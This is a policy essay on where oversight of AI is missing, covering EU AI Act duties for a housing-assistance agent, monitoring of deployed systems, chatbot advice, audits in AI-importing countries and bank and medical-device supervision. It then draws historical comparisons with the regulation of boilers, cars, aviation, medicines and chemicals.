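Auditors, inspectors and incident databases catch faults only where someone is assigned to look for them. For some uses of AI no one is assigned, and for others the person assigned can't see enough of the system to check it. Following one system from the laboratory to an office shows where these gaps occur.

Suppose a town in the EU buys an AI agent that ranks applicants for housing assistance. One company trained the general-purpose model, a second built the agent on top of it, and a third runs the service the agent uses to look up household incomes. Deciding who gets public assistance is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The table shows the main duties that will apply once the high-risk rules start in December 2027. *Regulating AI Agents* is the source for most of it.

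| Step | Who has to check | What they have to do | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and releasing the model | Model developer | Assess the most serious risks and report on them, if the model is among the most capable | AI Office |
| Building the agent | Company that sells the agent | Assess its own product, register it and plan how to monitor it | National authority |
| Running the income service | Nobody directly | Whatever the contract with the agent's builder requires | None |
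| Purchase | Town | Assess the effects on people's rights before first use | National authority |
| Adaptation | Whoever gives a system a new, high-risk purpose | Take over the builder's duties | National authority |
| Daily use | Town | Assign trained staff, watch for risks and suspend use if they arise | National authority |

The income service is the only use in the table with no one assigned to check it, but the checks on several others are weaker than they look. Builders decide for themselves whether their products are high-risk, and the answer is often unclear. When experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI under the Act, they couldn't decide how to classify nearly 40% of them.

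If a town buys a general office assistant and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants, the town takes on the builder's duties. The builder normally has to help by handing over technical documents and explaining how the system tends to fail. But a loophole exempts the builder from helping if it "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the product for high-risk uses.

The builder must design ways for people to oversee the agent in daily use and explain these measures to the town. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act doesn't clearly require the town to put the more complex measures in place. A regulator might disagree, since deployers such as the town must follow the builder's instructions.

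The United States has no comparable chain of duties. Federal agencies must check their own high-impact systems, but a private company's duties depend on its industry and on state law.

### After release

Developers do most of their testing before release, in controlled conditions. Some faults appear only in use, because an AI system can give different answers to the same question and real users ask things no tester thought of. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, held three workshops on monitoring, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and lists "Who monitors?" among the questions the field has not settled.

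Part of the difficulty is that no single organisation has enough information. Suppose the town's housing agent starts to rank large families lower after the developer updates the model. The developer never sees the rankings, and the town, which does, may not know that the model changed. The builder might be able to connect the new rankings to the update, but only if both the town and the developer tell it what they know. Rao and colleagues describe this kind of information sharing as immature. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on, and some developers have promised business customers not to share theirs.

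Even an organisation with all the records would have trouble deciding what to do with them. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop participant said, and others didn't know what should happen once a monitor finds something odd. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many deployers monitor their systems.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that governments' AI safety institutes don't fill this role because their mandates don't cover systems already in use. The report from CAISI, one of these institutes, shows at least an interest in the subject but doesn't assign the job to CAISI or anyone else. The AI Act will require builders of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but only once its postponed rules take effect.

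### Agents

Monitoring matters even more for agents, because what an agent does depends on where it works and what it has permission to use. *Regulating AI Agents* describes experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An accurate report on its performance at Anthropic could therefore have been a poor guide to its performance at the Journal.

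EU regulators learn about agents mostly from reports by model developers. The developer of a highly capable model notifies the AI Office during training, submits a plan for managing risks, and delivers a report on the model by the time of release. Developers must keep their assessments up to date, but can generally do so through periodic reports. These reports don't show how an agent behaves in a particular workplace, or which tools and permissions its users have given it since. If a town lets the AI agent that ranks its housing applicants send rejection letters too, the risk rises immediately, and the next report on the model won't include the change.

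The Act's rules also depend on a person being able to follow what a system is doing and halt it in a "safe state", but an agent that has already sent the letters can't return to such a state. Reporting serious incidents is harder too, because somebody has to link the harm to the system when the model, the income service and the town's own settings may all have contributed. The builder must then investigate, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to send regulators the results.

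Regulators can demand records and even enter premises without warning, so they don't have to rely on reports. But to use these powers well, they need to know which of many thousands of agents to look at. *Regulating AI Agents* recommends giving regulators a continuing view of how agents behave, and having one central body pool the information that companies already have to provide. The continuing view would run into the same privacy problems as sharing logs.

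The paper analyses legal texts because the high-risk rules have not yet been enforced, and regulators may interpret their powers broadly. But it also concentrates on the case the rules cover best, an agent that counts as high-risk and runs on one of the most capable models. An agent that writes software for a small firm may not count as high-risk, in which case fewer of these duties would apply to it.

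### Chatbots that give medical, legal or emotional advice

Someone with chest pain could ask a doctor, a symptom-checking app or a general-purpose chatbot. A licensing board oversees the doctor. If a company sells the app for diagnosis, the app is a medical device and a regulator oversees the company. The chatbot may give the same advice as the app, but its developer sells it for almost any purpose. In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration can treat a product as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, not on what people ask it. Law and psychotherapy have a similar gap, because their licensing rules were written for human practitioners.

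These rules give a developer a reason to keep its product general. A chatbot marketed for diagnosing heart disease would need a regulator's approval, but a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same questions may not.

The AI Act also relies on intended use, but the European Commission has tried to make it harder for developers to avoid the high-risk category. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its developer consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This would help most with uses in the areas the Act lists, such as education and the justice system. The list doesn't cover a tenant's questions to a chatbot about an eviction notice, or a widower's nightly conversations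 with one.

These users also have no deployer, because the Act's definition of the term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Nobody therefore has a duty to train staff, watch for risks or suspend a faulty system, and the people who needed advice have to judge the answer themselves.

Some oversight applies to the developers of AI models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has developers of the most capable ones assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last is relevant to people who depend on a chatbot emotionally. The four don't include errors such as a wrong drug dose or a missed court deadline, although developers also have to look for other risks that could spread on a large scale. Injured users can sue, but only after the harm has happened.

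No authority is assigned to regularly sample the answers people get from chatbots and have doctors or lawyers grade them, so the public can't tell how often the advice is wrong. The advice isn't necessarily bad, and for someone who can't afford a lawyer, a chatbot may be much better than nothing. But because so many adults already turn to chatbots for therapy or companionship, this is one of the largest uses of AI that no one is assigned to check.

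### Countries that import AI

Many countries buy or adapt AI systems that companies and universities built elsewhere, and have no one in the country to assess them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. They counted an audit only if outsiders examined a specific system's training data, behavior or effects and documented their findings. They excluded news investigations and studies of national readiness for AI.

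Researchers found fewer than 20 audits and assessments, or about 10 to 15 under the strictest definition. They found no fully published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

The numbers are rough. The paper doesn't explain in detail how its authors searched, and the cases it describes include two unpublished audits. It contrasts the count with 524 British firms that sell AI assurance, but this compares audits with firms, and there is no equivalent count of audits for richer countries. Both authors work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they would benefit if funders followed their advice to require more. Still, the total would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the overall conclusion.

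In one of the unpublished audits, conducted in 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a system that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. The system predicted which children the authorities would separate from their families, because the model could predict that outcome best, but officials described it as finding children whose rights were in danger. A child in serious danger whom the authorities had never noticed could therefore get a low score.

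The system's advertised accuracy was 0.94, which means that if someone picks one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model gives the first child the higher score 94% of the time. Caseworkers needed to know how many alerts would be wrong and how many separations the system would miss, which is hard to guess from that score. About three in 1,000 children are separated. The system raises an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and those alerts caught 73% of the separations. Out of 100,000 children, it would therefore flag 5,000, including about 219 of the 300 whom the authorities later separated, and miss the other 81. Roughly 96% of the flagged children would never have been separated, which might be acceptable if an alert brings a family extra help.

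The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The authors assume the system is still running.

A similar audit had a better outcome. Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospitals when a patient is getting worse, had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, Eticas found that among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the alerts for men were correct, compared with 39% of those for women. The system was also more likely to miss women of that age who were in danger. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for the audit and published it, so other hospitals could read the findings.

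Courts sometimes do the checking instead. After civil society groups sued over facial recognition in Buenos Aires, court-appointed experts found that officials had used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list it was meant for. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches people's records across government databases, but couldn't get access to it.

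This problem can be large even where few people use AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use general-purpose AI. The scored children weren't users, and one government purchase can expose millions of people to AI even if they have never opened a chatbot.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of money more than a lack of skill, and argue that auditors will appear once somebody requires and pays for audits. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, commits about $4.25 billion but allocates less than 0.5% of it, at most $21 million, to oversight and governance. Yet they also call state capacity "the binding constraint", because a landslide warning is useless if nobody can evacuate the village. The two claims are only partly compatible, because a development bank can pay for an audit, as it did in Brazil, but can't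 make a ministry act on the result or even publish it.

### Medical devices

Medicine and banking had supervisors long before generative AI, so they are a good test of how much an existing supervisor helps. The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had passed 1,000 entries by 2025. Most of these devices analyse medical images. Nearly all reached the market after their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to products already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

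Someone has a duty to check these products at most stages. The maker must submit evidence before sale and afterwards report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA can also approve a maker's plan for future software updates, so that the maker doesn't need a new review for each one.

Follow-up after sale is weaker than the review before it, because reporting rules written for pumps and pacemakers work best when something visibly breaks. If a hospital buys a new scanner and its software starts to miss slightly more tumours, no single patient's case looks like a malfunction. Someone has to compare the software's results with patients' outcomes, as Eticas did in Brazil, but the FDA doesn't generally require each hospital to do this.

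A 2016 law exempts certain software that advises doctors from FDA oversight, provided that the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. A chatbot that summarises a patient's history for a doctor may also fall outside the rules, even though the doctor could miss an allergy that the summary left out. The FDA therefore reduces the unchecked use of products with a declared medical purpose, but much of the use of general products remains unchecked.

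### Bank models

In April 2026 three American bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance on the use of models that dated from 2011. The new guidance still covers how banks should test a model, compare its predictions with results and decide who is responsible for it, including when they buy it from a vendor. But it excludes generative and agentic AI, which *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, calls "novel and rapidly evolving".

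The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers conventional credit-scoring formulas but not agents that handle loan applications. Even for the formulas, it says a bank will not face "supervisory criticism" for ignoring the guidance. For the tools it leaves out, the guidance tells banks to use their own risk management to decide on suitable controls, in a passage quoted by American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

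The examiners moved faster than the guidance. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine* that by early July the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. In September, an umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The same month, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners could do much without new rules.

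In the autumn the OCC also gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) advises them to judge a system by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can ask what the bank allows an agent to do, who can intervene, and how the bank would keep working if the agent failed.

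The federal gap began to close within about six months. The regulators could act this quickly because examiners already visited the banks and had the right to see the banks' records. The EU, by comparison, has to name many of its authorities before they can ask anything.

But the framework consists of questions and examples and doesn't impose new requirements on banks. Examiners may also find it harder to act on a bad answer. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to step in.

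The framework also covers only the AI that banks themselves use. If a customer's own agent, supplied by an AI company, moves the customer's savings into a bad investment, no bank examiner has the job of checking that agent.

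## Earlier technologies whose oversight caught up

Steam boilers, cars, aircraft and medicines all came into wide use in the United States before anyone could check them properly. All four now have regulators or inspectors with staff, powers and methods, and the dangers that prompted the laws have shrunk. That alone doesn't prove that oversight made them safer. Experience, liability and better engineering could explain much of the improvement, as the normal-technology view holds, or the improvement may have required new agencies with money, as the political view holds. These explanations can be partly tested by checking accident records to see whether safety improved before or after the agencies were created.

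### Steamboat boilers

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that passengers and crews travelled a combined 50 million miles on the steamboats of the Mississippi and the other western rivers in 1825, and about 2 billion in 1852. The boilers often exploded at or near the dock, because the pumps that fed them water ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, so the water level fell and the heat weakened the exposed metal. By one estimate, steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

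The US government paid for research on boiler explosions before it regulated steamboats. In 1830 the Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia scientists and craftsmen, to find out why boilers burst. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories. Steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure caused explosions, but the tests showed that a slow rise was just as deadly. The institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law only in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people.

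The 1838 act required boiler inspections every six months but created no agency to carry them out. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, explains why the arrangement failed. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint a competent inspector, but the act didn't define competence, and the judge often lived far from the port. The owner then paid the inspector five dollars. Since boats passed through many districts, captains could pick the most lenient inspector, and strict inspectors lost business. AI auditors face similar pressure when their clients choose and pay them.

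The act also relied on the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence, and captains or engineers whose carelessness killed someone could face manslaughter charges. Juries disliked convicting them. In ten years there were only 18 federal prosecutions and nine convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties wholly or partly cancelled. Langlois and colleagues add that few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't afford to pay damages. Insurers didn't make up for this either, since by 1842 they had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions.

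In August 1852 Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers with an inspectorate. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local inspectors. Local inspectors now received a fixed salary, and the owners' fees went to the Treasury. One inspector examined the hull and another the boilers, because few people understood both. Inspectors could board without notice, question witnesses under oath, and refuse or revoke the licences of boats, pilots and engineers. If one district ordered repairs, the owner could no longer get the order changed in another.

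The inspectors also had a reliable method, the hydrostatic test. They filled a boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or crack during the test, far less violently than if it burst under steam.

Oversight under the 1852 steamboat act began quickly. The Senate confirmed the first seven supervising inspectors within a week of the act's passage, and by early November they had approved their forms and first rules. In March 1853 the Cincinnati inspectors suspended the licences of pilots who had collided in fog without sounding their signals often enough. But the pay in some ports was too low to keep competent people, and ferries, tugs and freight boats remained subject to the weak 1838 act.

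The table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers.

| Years | Federal law in force | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837 | None | 23 | 221 |
| 1848–1852 | 1838 act | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–1860 | 1852 act | 2 | 28 |

The rate of steamboat boiler explosions had fallen by almost two thirds before the inspectorate started work. The historian John Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" described an unregulated industry that failed until the government stepped in. Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 act and think the industry was steadily getting safer by itself. Mechanics made many small improvements, and just before 1852 boats widely adopted a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers at the dock. Ownership also became more concentrated, which gave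 each owner more reason to train and supervise the crew.

The 1852 act still made a large difference. The explosion rate was about 65% lower once the act applied, after adjusting for the existing trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. The western rivers had 47 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with about 131 if the earlier trend had continued.

The new pumps may have helped, as may a government report on the causes of explosions, of which 10,000 copies were printed in 1849. But the economists found no similar break in 1848 or 1850, so the law fits the timing better.

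Some of the government's measures were useless. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury had put an alarm called the Evans safety guard on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. The alarm apparently worked badly, and engineers resisted it until it fell out of use in the early 1860s.

Inspection also failed to prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,000 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The boat was carrying more than five times as many people as its certificate allowed. According to Design World, the excess load made the boat sway, which shifted the water inside boilers that already held too little.

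On land, boilers in factories and sawmills had no federal inspectors. A year after the *Sultana* exploded, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Its records, quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, show that 170 boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people. In 1897 there were 365 explosions. Industry was using many more boilers by then, so the danger from each may have fallen, but private inspection had not solved the problem.

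Engineers wrote the main standard for land boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers drafted rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed after an explosion in 1906, according to the society's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. In 1914 the society published a national boiler code, over the objections of some manufacturers and railway managers. States then wrote the code into law, which gave inspectors and manufacturers a common standard for inspection and design. By then, federal inspectors had been testing the boilers of passenger steamboats for more than 60 years.

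### Cars

In 1925, motor vehicles killed about 17 Americans for every 100 million miles driven. In the years just before the 1852 act, exploding steamboat boilers had killed about 11 people for every 100 million miles travelled. The first rate counts miles driven by vehicles and the second counts miles travelled by people, so they aren't fully comparable, but they are of the same order of magnitude. Congress nevertheless waited until 1966 to create a car safety agency. One reason may be that crashes kill a few people at a time. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought "the shock of individual disasters" had moved legislators to regulate steamboats more than the total losses had.

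Cars spread even faster than steamboats. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900, 9.2 million in 1920 and 26.7 million in 1929, roughly one for every five Americans. Yearly traffic deaths rose from 36 to 29,592 over the same period.

For decades, oversight covered drivers and roads more than cars themselves. States licensed drivers, police enforced speed limits and engineers built safer roads, but no federal agency could tell a manufacturer how to build a car. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the industry of neglecting safety in car design. Traffic deaths had risen every year since 1961, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. A later law let it order recalls. The agency that does this work has been called the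 National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970.

NHTSA sets standards, such as how well a car must protect people in a crash, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. The agency then buys and tests some of the cars rather than inspecting every one. It also has data on every fatal crash on public roads since 1975, including details of the vehicles, roads and drivers.

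| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 (highest rate) | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2014 (lowest rate) | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Most of the fall in the death rate came before the federal agency existed. The rate fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 1926 to 1966 and by 3.3% a year over the next 40 years, which suggests that the agency had a modest benefit. But from 1921 to 1961 the rate fell by 3.9% a year. If it had kept falling by 2.6% a year from 1966, about 58,000 people would have died in 2006, compared with about 34,000 if it had fallen by 3.9% a year. The actual number was 42,708, so the national death rate can't be used to determine whether regulation helped.

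Other factors also affected the death rate. Road deaths fell by 9,000 in 1974, after an oil embargo raised fuel prices and Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save petrol. Emergency medicine improved too, so people survived injuries that would once have killed them.

Studies of particular safety features provide better evidence, because researchers can compare similar crashes with and without the feature. In 2015 NHTSA estimated from such comparisons that vehicle safety technology had saved about 614,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The agency was partly judging its own work, and the total includes features that manufacturers installed before any rule required them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. Later research has generally found that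 riskier driving offsets at most part of the benefit.

Seat belts also needed more than one kind of oversight. Federal rules required them in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Use rose after states began requiring it in 1984. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* credits the long-term improvement in road safety to changes in drivers' behaviour as well as vehicle technology.

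The size of that improvement depends on the measure, as it does for AI incidents. From 1937 to 2023, deaths per mile fell by 91%, but deaths per 100,000 people fell by only 56%, from 30.8 to 13.4, because Americans now drive much more. Regulators made each mile safer without limiting how many miles people drove.

### Civil aviation

American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. At the end of the decade, they had roughly one fatal accident for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's US airlines, which fly billions of miles a year, would have thousands of fatal accidents annually.

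Much of the aviation industry wanted regulation, because people were afraid to fly. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and maintain beacons along the air routes. Federal oversight began when airlines were still tiny, so it could grow with them. Regulators also knew which pilots and aircraft they had to check, because both needed federal papers to fly commercially between states.

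The Commerce Department also investigated crashes, including ones where its own beacons, radio stations or rules might have been at fault. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department mostly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress gave investigations to a separate board in 1938. After several reorganisations, the National Transportation Safety Board took them over in 1967, and it became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The safety board can't issue rules or fines, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the regulator has to respond to them in public.

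In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers weren't keeping aircraft apart in that airspace. After the collision, Congress increased funding for radar and controllers, and in 1958 it created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

But investigators learn about a danger only after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's.

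The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports in 1976. Its analysts can call the person who filed a report for more details, and they remove identifying information before sharing the report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. Pilots, controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports.

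The aviation reporting system works because reporters gain something, and the people who read the reports understand flying and can warn everyone affected. Like the AI incident databases, though, it can't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary.

The result is among the best safety records of any form of transport. No crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one passenger from February 2009 until January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died.

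Oversight was only one of the reasons flying became safer. Jet engines were far more reliable than piston engines, and simulators let crews practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Airlines also had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes. But regulators and investigators often determined how quickly a safety improvement reached every aircraft. After the Dulles crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

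Small private aircraft offer a rough comparison with airlines. The same agency regulates them and their pilots can file the same confidential reports, but they have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, many times the airlines' rate. The comparison can't isolate the effect of oversight, because private pilots face looser rules and fewer inspections but also have less training, fly simpler aircraft and often fly alone. It does suggest that licences and incident reports weren't enough by themselves to make the airlines so safe.

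### Medicines

By 1900, Americans could buy thousands of "patent medicines" without a prescription. Many contained alcohol, opium or cocaine, and sellers didn't have to list them on the label. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required labels to disclose such ingredients and banned false statements about what a medicine contained. But a company could still sell a new drug without testing it or asking the government for permission.

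In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and the company tested the mixture for flavour and appearance but not for safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the bottles, and they recovered most of what the company had made. The agency had the staff to act but hardly any legal basis. It could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

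Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant.

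Thalidomide is the clearest evidence in these four histories that oversight prevented harm. The same drug reached different countries at about the same time, so better chemistry or medicine can't explain the difference in outcomes. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany, which had no comparable safety review. The United States had 17 known cases, although the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients. The law gave Kelsey, the reviewer, the power to delay the drug, but a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60-day review period run out.

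The near miss helped pass stricter amendments in 1962. Companies now had to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and they couldn't sell it until the FDA actively approved it. The FDA also had to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene expert panels. By 1984 the agency had completed action on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Experience and competition had not driven these products off the market, because patients and even doctors find it hard to tell a useless drug from one that works slowly or only for some people.

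The stricter rules required much more work from the FDA, and its staff didn't keep pace. In the late 1980s the FDA took about two and a half years on average to approve a new drug. Patients were waiting for treatments, and AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters. Companies lost sales during every month of delay, so many were willing to pay for faster reviews.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval of a drug. The fee began at about $100,000 for a full application and now exceeds $4 million. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines, at first 12 months for most applications and six for urgent ones. The fees paid for about 600 additional staff within a few years. Congress also required tax funding for drug reviews to stay above a set level, so that the fees would add to it rather than replace it.

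The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because the Food and Drug Administration had already begun speeding up reviews of drugs for AIDS and other serious diseases. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues examined approvals from 1977 to 2000 and found that the number of review staff affected approval times more than whether industry fees or taxes paid for the staff. More money from Congress could therefore have had much the same effect, but for years Congress hadn't provided it.

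Faster reviews may also have made drug approvals less reliable. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that companies later withdrew these drugs for safety reasons more often than drugs approved at other times. Such withdrawals are rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding suggests that reviewers who were short of time approved some drugs they would otherwise have questioned for longer, even though the agency now had more staff.

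## Earlier technologies whose oversight stayed behind or slipped back

Oversight of boilers, cars, aircraft and medicines eventually caught up with the technology, but those four cases aren't enough to tell how often that happens. Oversight of industrial chemicals, e-cigarettes and social media lagged for years after legislators had noticed the problem. In financial auditing and aircraft certification, oversight caught up and then fell behind again.

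### Industrial chemicals

Congress began debating a law on toxic chemicals in 1971. Industry and environmental groups both objected to the drafts, and the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* describes a long stalemate that ended in compromises in 1976, an election year. The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review new chemicals and those already on the market. When reviews began in 1979, companies were already selling about 62,000 chemicals, and they could keep selling them without testing any.

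Before the EPA could require testing of a chemical, it had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary, according to *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson's (2006) testimony for GAO. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an "unreasonable risk" or that companies made a lot of it and exposed many people or much of the environment to it. To show a possible risk, the EPA often needed the data that the test would have produced. Each testing rule took between two and ten years.

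By 1994 the EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2% of 62,000 chemicals, according to GAO. By 2006 it had ordered tests for fewer than 200 of them and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. It had tried to phase out most uses of asbestos in 1989, but GAO says a federal appeals court struck down the rule two years later for lack of "substantial evidence". EPA officials told GAO that the legal standard discouraged them from attempting further bans.

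The EPA did better with new chemicals, because companies had to notify it 90 days before they started production. They didn't have to test the chemicals, so the agency often estimated a chemical's toxicity by comparing it with similar, better-known ones. Even with these rough estimates, it had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals by 2006.

In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests of chemicals and gave it deadlines for its reviews. The agency missed most of them. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency typically completed less than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals on time. The EPA said the main reason was a shortage of staff and other resources. By October 2026, 38 existing chemicals had entered the new process, according to EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*. The agency had finished evaluating 22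 and issued final rules to control the risks of five.

About 42,000 chemicals are in active use in the United States. Most probably don't need a full evaluation, but even if only 1% did, evaluating them would take the EPA almost two centuries at its pace since 2016. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that companies or trade groups had challenged all five rules in court, and that the EPA was planning to amend at least two.

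The agency's lateness also costs it money. Manufacturers of a chemical under evaluation jointly owe about $4.3 million, but the first half is due only some months after the EPA publishes the evaluation's final scope. The EPA is late with the scopes for its five newest chemicals, so it can't collect those fees before its power to charge them expires. Congress has extended that power only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). The EPA also plans to cut about 61 full-time posts from this work.

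The pace of technological change explains little of this delay, since a solvent sold in 1979 has the same formula today. The European Union has placed the burden of proof on companies since 2007, when it began to require safety data for any chemical they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, which gives regulators files to check, though they have found many of them deficient.

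### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes reached American shops in about 2007. The FDA tried to block them as unapproved medical products, but a court ruled in 2010 that the agency could generally regulate them only as tobacco products. Congress had given the FDA authority over cigarettes in 2009 and allowed it to add other tobacco products by rule. The agency didn't complete a rule covering e-cigarettes until 2016. By then, American teenagers had been using e-cigarettes more than any other tobacco product for two years.

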